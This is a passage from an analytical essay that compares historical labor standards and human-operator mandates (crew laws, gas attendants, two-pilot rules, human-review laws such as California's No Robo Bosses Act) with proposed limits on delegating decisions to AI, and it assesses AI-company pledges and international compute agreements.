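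In July 1995 the manufacturers' association, the ILO and UNICEF agreed on a more orderly way to remove the remaining children. Factories would stop hiring children under 14 and keep the ones they already employed until school places were ready. Children who enrolled would be paid 300 taka a month, about $7, and factories would offer their jobs to adult relatives where possible. More than 8,000 children enrolled in the special schools, and within a few years the share of factories where monitors found children fell from over 40% to under 5%. But the stipend was less than many children had earned, and most of the children owners had already dismissed got nothing.

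The monitors also checked only the factories they knew about. In 2015 researchers at New York University surveyed 479 garment factories in two parts of Dhaka and classed 32% of them as informal subcontractors. Of these, 91% did at least some work for export. The labor scholars Mark Anner and Jennifer Bair disputed the researchers' national totals, and the two areas may not represent the whole country. Felipe Caro and colleagues (2021) measured the problem more directly. They studied more than 30,000 of one large sourcing company's orders and found that suppliers had subcontracted about 36% of them without permission. Buyers could have anticipated much of this, because a factory's past behavior was a good predictor of whether it would subcontract without permission again.

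Most working children do not work in export factories. The ILO and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were in child labor in 2024, including 54 million in hazardous work, down from a total of 160 million in 2020. About 61% worked in agriculture and only 13% in industry. In the 2020 count, 72% worked within their own families, where most bans do not apply.

### Following the work

Governments have tried to stop banned practices from moving to subcontractors by making the company at the top liable for them. The recommendation accompanying the ILO's Home Work Convention suggests this for homeworkers' pay, so that an employer who hires through a middleman still owes the money if the middleman disappears. Since 2022 California has made clothing brands liable for the unpaid wages of the people who sew for them, however many contractors are in between. Federal investigators found wage violations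 at 85% of the garment contractors they examined in Southern California in 2016 and at 80% in 2022. The samples were small and the law was new, but the figures do not suggest a rapid change. Workers still have to file a claim, and many fear being fired or deported if they do.

Liability is also of little use if nobody knows who did the work. From 1891, Britain required employers in some trades to keep lists of their outworkers, but inspectors struggled to check whether the lists were complete. Football manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan, went further in 1997. Under an agreement with the ILO and UNICEF, they moved stitching out of homes and into registered centers, where monitors could see who was working. Child labor in the centers became rare, but many women who had stitched at home lost that income because they could not travel to a center or their families would not let them. In 2006 Nike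 dropped its main supplier in Sialkot after finding that the company had sent balls out to homes again.

Schooling and cash grants address a family's reasons for sending a child to work, so they can also reach children who work on farms and in homes. In Edmonds and Shrestha's data, the rise in paid work at the legal working age was nine times larger in countries where compulsory schooling also ended at that age. Teachers can notice absences more easily than inspectors can find working children. Mexico's program of grants to poor mothers, long known as Oportunidades, required regular school attendance and significantly reduced children's paid work and the time girls spent on chores.

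An earlier American attempt at cash support did less to reduce child labor. Between 1910 and 1920, forty states created pensions for poor mothers, mostly widows, partly so that their children would not have to work. Child labor did not fall faster in the states and counties with more generous pensions. The payments were small and reached few families, and only a handful of states required the children to attend school. New Jersey did, and its law called for six visits a year to each family. But in 1918 the state had only eight part-time investigators, and the head of the responsible board thought they could manage two visits at most.

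## What became of laws that required a human operator?

A human-operator mandate is a law that requires a person, or a set number of people, to operate or supervise a machine or to make a decision. Unlike most labor standards, which limit how employers treat workers, it limits how far employers can do without them. These laws are the closest precedent for a limit on delegation to AI, and many did not last.

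Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to take charge of any engine on a public road. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help with frightened horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour, or two in a town. A constable could check for a breach by looking for the man in front. In January 1896 a constable in Kent chased Walter Arnold's motor car on a bicycle. A court fined Arnold a shilling for speeding at eight miles an hour and also convicted him of having too few people in charge.

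The man required to walk ahead of each vehicle was useful while the roads were full of horses. His wages mattered little to the owner of a traction engine that hauled many tons, but requiring the same crew for a two-seat car made the car pointless. In 1878 Parliament dropped the requirement that he carry a flag and cut the distance he had to walk ahead to twenty yards. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from the crew rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour, while heavier engines stayed under stricter rules. British motorists blamed the old law for the lead French and German carmakers had built up. They may have been right about the early 1890s, but hardly any cars were for sale before then.

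### Firemen without fires

In the early twentieth century, American railroad unions persuaded many states to pass full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of workers on a train. An Arkansas law of 1907 required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on a freight train of 25 cars or more. The unions argued that a long train needed people to watch the cars and to warn other trains when it stopped. The railroads answered that air brakes and automatic couplers had taken over much of the brakemen's work. The Arkansas legislature had anticipated this argument and required the full crew whatever equipment the train had. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1911.

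Diesel engines made the dispute harder for the unions. A fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and the boiler, which a diesel doesn't have. The railroads still agreed in 1937 to keep firemen on most diesels. The unions said that a second person in the cab could watch for signals and take over if the engineer collapsed. By the late 1950s the railroads were campaigning against what they called featherbedding, or pay for unnecessary work.

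In August 1963 Congress averted a national strike by sending the dispute over firemen's jobs to compulsory arbitration. That November the arbitrators let the railroads eliminate about 90% of these jobs in freight and yard service, and let local union officials choose which ones to keep. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally stay until they retired, so the railroads had to wait for much of the saving.

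The Supreme Court confirmed in 1966 that the award did not override state law, and two years later it upheld the Arkansas crew laws again. A lower court had found that the extra workers did little for safety, but the justices held that the evidence conflicted and that legislators should weigh it. The railroads did better with voters, who repealed crew laws in California in 1964 and in Washington in 1966. In 1972 the union agreed to phase out most of the remaining firemen. Later agreements cut the number of brakemen, and by the 1990s most freight trains ran with just an engineer and a conductor.

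### The second person on the train

The unions then defended a crew of two. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, but a federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024 the agency adopted a rule requiring two people on most trains. A railroad can apply to run trains with one person if it assesses the risks, and some small railroads that already ran one-person trains may continue to do so under certain conditions. Railroads challenged the rule in court that year.

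Supporters of two-person train crews often cite the disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer working alone parked an oil train for the night without setting enough handbrakes, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A second person might have set more brakes or noticed the mistake, although Canadian investigators could not establish that a second person would have prevented the accident. Conductors also deal with breakdowns and can separate a stopped train to let an ambulance through a crossing.

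Opponents of requiring two-person crews point out that many European freight trains have one driver, though those trains are usually much shorter. They add that on major American lines, automatic systems now stop trains that miss a signal, and that the train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had three people aboard. That derailment shows only that a crew cannot prevent every accident. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration conceded that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. So few American freight trains ran with one person that researchers had little to compare, and a rule that keeps two people on nearly every train will keep that evidence scarce.

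### Pumps, cockpits and trucks

New Jersey has banned self-service gasoline since 1949, officially to prevent fires and other hazards. But Irving Reingold, who ran a station there, said decades later that his competitors had persuaded the legislature to stop him from letting drivers fill their own tanks at a discount. The ban has since become popular with customers, and in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone pump their gas. Oregon adopted a similar ban in 1951 and relaxed it first in rural areas. Since 2023 it has allowed self-service throughout the state, but stations in the more populous counties must still offer attendants at some pumps.

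Many airline cockpit crews once included a flight engineer as a third member. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that new airliners designed for two pilots were safe without a flight engineer, and the job gradually disappeared. The two-pilot rule is still in force. Manufacturers have explored letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, but in 2025 a study for the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

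California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, supported the bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. State regulations still kept driverless heavy trucks off public roads, and in April 2025 officials proposed letting companies test them. Meanwhile, Aurora, an autonomous trucking company, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, but said the observer would not drive.

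### Which mandates lasted

The cost of an operator partly explains why some of these rules lasted longer than others. Suppose an operator costs $400 a trip. That adds five cents a ton on a train carrying 8,000 tons, and $2.50 to each fare on an airliner with 160 passengers. On a truck carrying 20 tons, it adds $20 a ton, which gives the owner a much stronger reason to fight the rule or move the business to Texas. Visibility does not explain the difference, because breaches of all these rules are easy to see.

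| Mandate | What became of it | What probably mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Three people with a road engine | Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896 | The crew made small cars useless |
| Firemen on diesels | Railroads phased them out after 1963 | Their main task had disappeared |
| Two people on freight trains | Federal rule adopted in 2024 | Low cost per ton, and tasks outside the cab |
| Attendants at gasoline pumps | New Jersey kept its ban and Oregon relaxed its own | Local competition and popularity |
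| Two airline pilots | Still required | Low cost per passenger, and fear of a crash |
| Operators in heavy autonomous trucks | Newsom vetoed two California bills | High cost per ton, and other states without the rule |

Whether a mandate lasts also depends on whether it covers competitors. A New Jersey gas station competes mostly with other New Jersey stations, which must also pay attendants. The full-crew laws covered railroads but not the trucks taking their freight. Political support can keep a mandate in force after its original purpose has gone, as it did for the firemen, but the mandate then looks like a subsidy, and its opponents can make that argument at every election.

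### A right to human review

Newer laws require a person to take part in a decision, which is much harder for an inspector to check than the number of people in a railroad cab. Such rules could affect many workplaces. In a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers, cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* (2026), 90% of U.S. managers worked at firms that used software to do some management tasks, such as allocating work or monitoring employees. The average in the European countries surveyed was 79%.

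The first global treaty with such a rule is the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026). The ILO's annual conference adopted it on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2026). It covers companies that use automated systems to organize work such as food delivery, taxi driving and data labeling, whether or not the workers are legally employees.

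Governments that ratify the treaty must require these platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or generate decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can ask for a review only if the platform has withheld money, suspended or deactivated their account, or ended their engagement. If an algorithm halved the number of deliveries it offered a courier, the courier could ask why, but the treaty would not entitle him to a review.

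The treaty requires platforms to have "appropriate human involvement" when they explain and review decisions. It does not define the phrase, require a person to take part in the original decision, or state that a reviewer must be able to reverse it. According to Human Rights Watch, the conference had planned to adopt a recommendation with more detailed guidance but ran out of time. Governments can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise, but they must explain why.

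The United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty. The American representative urged "extreme caution" about binding rules in a fast-changing part of the economy, according to The Straits Times' *World’s first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*. Bot Populi (2026) counts 14 governments that abstained, including Canada, India, Japan and Britain. (It also lists Australia, which Human Rights Watch count among the supporters.)

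The treaty takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it could not bind any country before June 2027. Campaigns for ratification were still under way in several countries in 2026. Spanish unions wanted their country to be the first to write the treaty into its law (El Periódico de Ceuta's *CCOO y UGT presionan a Yolanda Díaz*). Unions in Mauritius met their labor minister in September (BWI's *Mauritius* (2026)), and supporters in Argentina were promoting ratification in late October (El Suburbano Digital's *La Provincia ratifica el compromiso para regular el trabajo en plataformas*).

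### Firing by software in California

California's rule applies before a dismissal instead of after it. Governor Newsom vetoed a first version in October 2025, objecting that it would have imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The vetoed bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026).

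On September 30, 2026, he signed a narrower bill, the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If it relies primarily on one, it must have a person corroborate the decision, and it cannot use the system's output if that person fails to do so or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on software and that a person reviewed the result.

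The bill's requirements for reviewers weakened as it was revised. The June version, summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), still required an independent investigation by a human reviewer. It also covered deactivation, the usual way to dismiss a platform driver. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lets the reviewer rely on the same data that the software used. If a warehouse system recommends firing a woman because her scanner recorded 80 items an hour instead of 100, a manager can corroborate the decision by checking the scanner log. He would discover that the scanner was faulty only by asking her or watching her work, and the law permits but does not require either.

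The Act does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so an employer can also claim that software was only one influence among several. Lawmakers partly dealt with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once a prosecutor or the state Labor Commissioner shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue under the Act themselves.

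The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes a manager four hours at $50 an hour, an employer that skips it saves $200, so the penalty alone deters skipping only if the chance of being caught is above 40%. Lawsuits by public prosecutors could cost much more. But instead of skipping the review, an employer can have a manager glance at the log for five minutes, at a cost of about $4, and then state in its notice that a person corroborated the result.

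### Limits in union contracts

Unions have also negotiated limits, some of which resemble the old crew laws. The Writers Guild of America won a contract in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Studios that sign it cannot count AI-written text as a writer's work or make a writer use AI. The contract also sets a minimum number of writers for many television series, such as three for a season of six episodes or fewer. Writers can check this minimum more easily than the AI rules, because they can see how many people are in the room but may not know whether a producer drafted an outline with a chatbot.

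Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their six-year contract, ratified in February 2025, keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment and reportedly requires employers to hire at least one worker for each semi-automated crane they add. The union has unusual power because the ports cannot easily move. Screenwriters have less, since studios can buy programs from producers outside the writers' contract and viewers can watch videos that no studio made.

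The California Act also does not apply where a collective agreement clearly waives it and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. This exemption could help a union that wants a stricter rule, such as an investigation by someone outside the worker's department, but a weak union might trade the Act's protection for higher pay.

### When the reviewer only signs

A person can satisfy many of these rules without exercising any judgment. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Software had identified the claims, and the doctors signed off on them in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered routine, inexpensive tests and helped it pay doctors faster.

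Reviewers who do look at each case also tend to follow the software. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, from what they were told was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less for the most experienced, from 82% to about 45%.

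In a 2025 University of Washington study, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, participants followed them about 90% of the time. Without recommendations, they chose white and nonwhite candidates at similar rates.

Better software may make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters 44 applications each to assess, with AI assistance of varying quality. Recruiters with the more accurate system put in less effort and made worse assessments than those with a weaker one. If this holds elsewhere, human review will become less useful as software improves, even though the software's remaining mistakes may be serious.

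Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But the combination tended to do better where people working alone were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because they could tell when to ignore it. Review may therefore be most useful where the reviewer has information the software lacks, such as why a worker was slow last week.

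Overall accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a reviewer's value. Suppose software recommends firing 1,000 people and is wrong about 50 of them. A reviewer who catches half of these errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct recommendations prevents 25 unjust dismissals and keeps about 48 employees who should have been fired. Total errors rise from 50 to about 73. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is, and a legislature may reasonably decide that wrongful firing is much worse.

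Defenders of human review reply that it can work if the reviewer has enough time, independent information and the power to overrule the software. An experiment with 199 people gives this some support. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that participants relied less on wrong AI advice when the program made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw its recommendation. But participants liked these versions less, and an employer would have to pay for the extra time.

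California's law bars the employer from using an output that the reviewer rejects, but it does not guarantee the reviewer time or new information. The reviewer also works for the employer and may worry about his own job if he rejects too many recommendations. The Alabama school principal had a similar worry when mill officials told him to certify children's ages.

Courts can sometimes tell when human review is only a formality. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may try to avoid the restriction by having a person approve the decision at the end. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court rejected this defense from Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. But the drivers had to sue to establish this, which most dismissed workers will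 never do.

An inspector could test reviewers more directly by slipping false recommendations in among the real ones. Airport security agencies already test screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. A reviewer who normally catches half of such errors has less than one chance in a thousand of missing ten in a row, so ten planted cases would be enough to expose someone who approves everything. The employer would have to keep the test secret from the reviewer and cancel any false dismissal before it reached a worker.

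## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Labor standards differ from limits on delegation to AI in several ways, and some of the differences may be large enough to defeat the comparison. For example, an inspector can count a train crew from the platform, but may need to plant errors to find out whether a reviewer is exercising judgment. Even so, learning why a successful policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson, as Hatz (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

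### What an inspector can see

A manager who weighs an AI system's advice and agrees with it leaves much the same record as one who accepts it unread. Suppose the software is wrong in 1% of cases, and a careful manager catches half of its errors and never overrules it by mistake. Over 200 decisions, there is a 37% chance that he never overrules it. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, that chance rises to about 90%. So as the software improves, it becomes harder to tell a careful manager from a careless one by how often they overrule it.

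On the other hand, software can record far more than a mill's time book did, including when a manager opened a file, how long he spent on it and what else he consulted. Such records revealed how quickly Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims. But the employer keeps the records, and a manager who knows he is being timed can leave a file open while he does something else. Delegation is therefore much harder to detect than a lighted shop window, though perhaps not much harder than overtime in a factory that keeps false time cards.

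### The price of keeping people in charge

A mill that stopped after ten hours instead of twelve gave up at most a sixth of its output, and faster machines did not change that fraction. The net cost of human review, however, can keep growing as the software improves. Suppose a review costs $25 and each error caught saves $1,000. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches half of the errors, review saves $50 per case, which is more than it costs. If the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, review saves $5 and the company loses $20 per case. A rival that drops review then gains an advantage it did not have before, and a fine that was large enough when the rule began may no longer deter it.

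The best reply is that a rule need not cover every decision. Airlines still fly with two pilots partly because the second adds little to each fare. A company could afford to have people decide whether to close a plant, even if reviewing every loan or invoice would ruin it. But this would not help much if people lose control through many small transfers, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. A bank's directors could approve its lending policy once a year while software made every loan and wrote the report they used to set the next policy. In war, some of the most important decisions are also those where waiting for a person is most dangerous.

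### Who would campaign for limits?

Mill workers knew how long they worked and what a shorter day would be worth to them. The loss of human control to AI, by contrast, is spread across almost everyone, and many of them also benefit from cheaper or faster services. No union or party exists to represent people who have lost influence over decisions.

But the contrast with the factory reformers is smaller than it looks. Most mill workers could not vote when Parliament passed the ten-hour law in 1847, and the children it protected had no union. Other people campaigned for them. Screenwriters and dockworkers have already bargained over AI, although mainly to protect their jobs and pay.

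Employees of AI companies may have more influence than factory workers did, because their employers compete to hire them. In July 2026 some of them published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that recruits can also put pressure on companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may praise a practice only to fit in. His larger objection is that by racing to build more powerful AI, Anthropic gives its rivals a reason to race too.

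Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Fear of catastrophe may produce an organized campaign, but its members would not necessarily care whether a landlord lets software choose his tenants.

### When governments are the competitors

American states that competed over child labor eventually had to obey a federal law, but no legislature can pass laws for both the United States and China. A government can also enforce a limit on its companies' delegation to AI while exempting its army, and other governments may have no way to check whether it has done so.

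*The Tragedy of Productivity* uses the war in Ukraine to show how quickly military competition can overwhelm restraint. Within two years, Russia and Ukraine went from deploying dozens of drones a month to thousands, despite years of international talks on weapons. But these countries were already at war, when agreement is hardest. People still piloted most of the drones remotely, so the example shows a failure to limit weapons more than a transfer of decisions to machines.

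Rival governments have sometimes agreed to limits. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under international control. Work that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. This suggests that China would be unlikely to accept limits on AI that froze an American lead, and that the United States might not want limits that ended it.

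### Fifty years for the mills

The main struggle over hours in British mills lasted about fifty years, from 1802 to 1853. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts slow political institutions with AI models that went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Progress may also be speeding up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found from Anthropic's internal data that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

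Some labor rules came quickly. Congress passed a tax on white phosphorus matches that eliminated them about fifteen months later, and clothing companies signed the Bangladesh Accord within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse. In both cases people could see the harm, and someone had already worked out a remedy. A gradual loss of control to AI might never produce an event like Rana Plaza, but reformers can still prepare a remedy in advance, as the unions in Bangladesh did.

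### Where AI may be easier

Few companies can build the most advanced AI systems. Six companies signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026, compared with 248 in the Bangladesh safety program. Training such systems takes thousands of specialized chips, which few firms can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments could therefore track new chips from the factory and find many existing ones through sales records and power consumption. British factory inspectors had no such advantage, because spinning machines came from many workshops.

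But these advantages help governments limit who trains advanced AI, not who relies on it. Once a company sells access to a trained system, millions of firms can hand decisions to it. Chip tracking may also become less useful, because better methods let developers achieve the same results with fewer chips.

AI could make it cheaper to monitor the firms that use it. Suppose an inspector paid $50 an hour needs ten minutes to check the record of one decision. Checking a million records would cost about $8.3 million. If software could check each record for five cents, the cost would be $50,000, and inspectors could concentrate on the suspicious cases. But governments would then be delegating much of the inspection to software, which might miss the same errors as the systems it checked. People would still need to check a random sample.

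### A score for difficulty

Ali Dasdan tries to weigh such considerations numerically in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He gives each problem a grade of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 on five conditions, multiplies the five grades and takes the fifth root. A higher result means competitors should find it harder to cooperate.

| Problem | Number of actors | Harm to others | Pressure to compete | Shared loss | Difficulty of enforcement | Index |
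|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours and other gains from productivity | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 251 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI near or above human level | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,981 |

Dasdan concludes that advanced AI is orders of magnitude harder to govern than climate change or nuclear weapons, but 3,981 is only about four times 1,000. He also chose the grades himself, on a scale that he calls somewhat arbitrary. Two changes would erase the difference between AI and nuclear weapons. If AI got the same grade as nuclear weapons for the number of actors, because so few companies work at the frontier, and also for enforcement, because inspectors can track chips, its index would fall to 1,000. If the problem were instead everyday delegation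 by millions of firms, the number of actors might deserve a 10,000, and the index would rise to about 6,310. (Dasdan rates today's AI competition at about 1,000, though his own grades for it give about 1,585.)

The index therefore does not show how much harder AI is to govern, though Dasdan is probably right that AI rules are harder to enforce than limits on working hours. He may also underrate partial success. He notes that Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800, and treats this as a sign that even strong institutions only partly overcome competition. But Germans still work about 450 fewer hours a year, which is more than eleven 40-hour weeks.

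Dasdan names events that would prove him wrong, such as a verified voluntary pause in AI development that lasts at least twelve months and includes major companies. Nothing close to this had happened by early December 2026.

### What AI companies have promised

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development, regardless of what its competitors did, if its safeguards were inadequate. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, it later pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. As with the New Zealand draper's closing agreement, any one competitor could keep this pledge from taking effect. In August, after several companies had slowed down, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that they had no formal agreement to do so.

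In September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first major stage of building it, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days after a large advance. The law would also require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and let the authorities block models that fail safety standards.

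The waiting period comes closest to a limit on delegation, since Amodei wants it to keep people involved in building new AI. But it only restricts which model a company may use, so the company can still hand over as much work as it likes. During the 14 days, Anthropic could give the same research to an older model. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The other measures mostly concern how companies train, secure, test and release their models. An insurer could let existing software reject claims without breaking any of them.

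Anthropic's delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when it is ready to proceed. The post accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

Independent evaluators could help, but the public may not see all of their findings. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data and let it interview researchers for its review, then redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The engineers who inspected Bangladeshi factories did not have this problem, because reporting a missing fire door does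 not help anyone build a more dangerous factory.

The White House accord is broader than any one company's pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the administration and the companies set on December 3. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January, but it risks mainly embarrassment if it misses a deadline.

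A company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory that pays for its own social audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so it could profit from stricter rules, but her question matters because the Karachi factory that burned in 2012 had a certificate. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. But Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that when the administration announced the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

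### Market access and the right to leave

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organization certify countries, not companies, for how well they oversee AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. The match convention closed its members' markets in a similar way, but no customs test can show whether a shirt's maker used AI from an uncertified country to plan production. Officials would have to rely on paperwork, as they do with forced labor, or exclude much of a country's trade. Refusing to sell chips is more practical, because chips are physical goods with few makers. Either measure would be weak against a holdout as large as the United States or China, because excluding it would be very costly for the certified countries.

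In 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted a stricter agreement that those two countries would lead. It would ban training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for training above 10<sup>22</sup>. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Members could use export controls and sanctions against holdouts, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

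The agreement would include so many countries because restraint by a few would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that it would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead. The agreement would slow the growth of what AI can do without limiting how much people delegate to it, because current AI applications would remain available and companies could keep handing decisions to them.

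A government may be more willing to sign if it knows how it can leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing power used in training. He recommends that the cap last for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A government could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, whereas the ILO's 1919 convention on hours was much harder to leave.

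Finke chose a four-month notice period because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data center, and he wanted members to be able to stay ahead if an outsider began building one. But a short notice period also makes it easier for a member to prepare in secret. A government could build data centers for permitted uses, give notice, and start a larger training run four months later. A rival that starts building on the day of the notice might need four to twelve months, so it could be up to eight months behind. Monitoring the chips would reduce this risk by revealing the preparations earlier.

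### Delegation worth having

The case for any limit also depends on how much delegation is harmful, and a great deal of it is useful. Automatic systems stop trains when engineers miss a signal, and a tired reviewer can overrule a correct decision. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Requiring a person for every automated decision would often be as wasteful as the Locomotive Act's requirement of a crew of three for a small car.

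Limits can also protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected that Amodei's plan would let large AI companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would enforce the rules, according to Freedom Bunker.

Part of his objection is right, because compliance costs fall more heavily on small firms. If audits, evaluators and security cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but half at one that earns $100 million. However, Amodei's proposals apply only to companies with AI at or near the frontier, so a serious challenger to the leading companies would have to comply, but a video startup would not unless it built such a system.

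The proposed waiting period is harder to explain as protection for the leaders, because it would restrain whichever company had just made a large advance and give the others two or three months to catch up. But Anthropic could still gain from it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. A law that made Google wait too would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than waiting alone.
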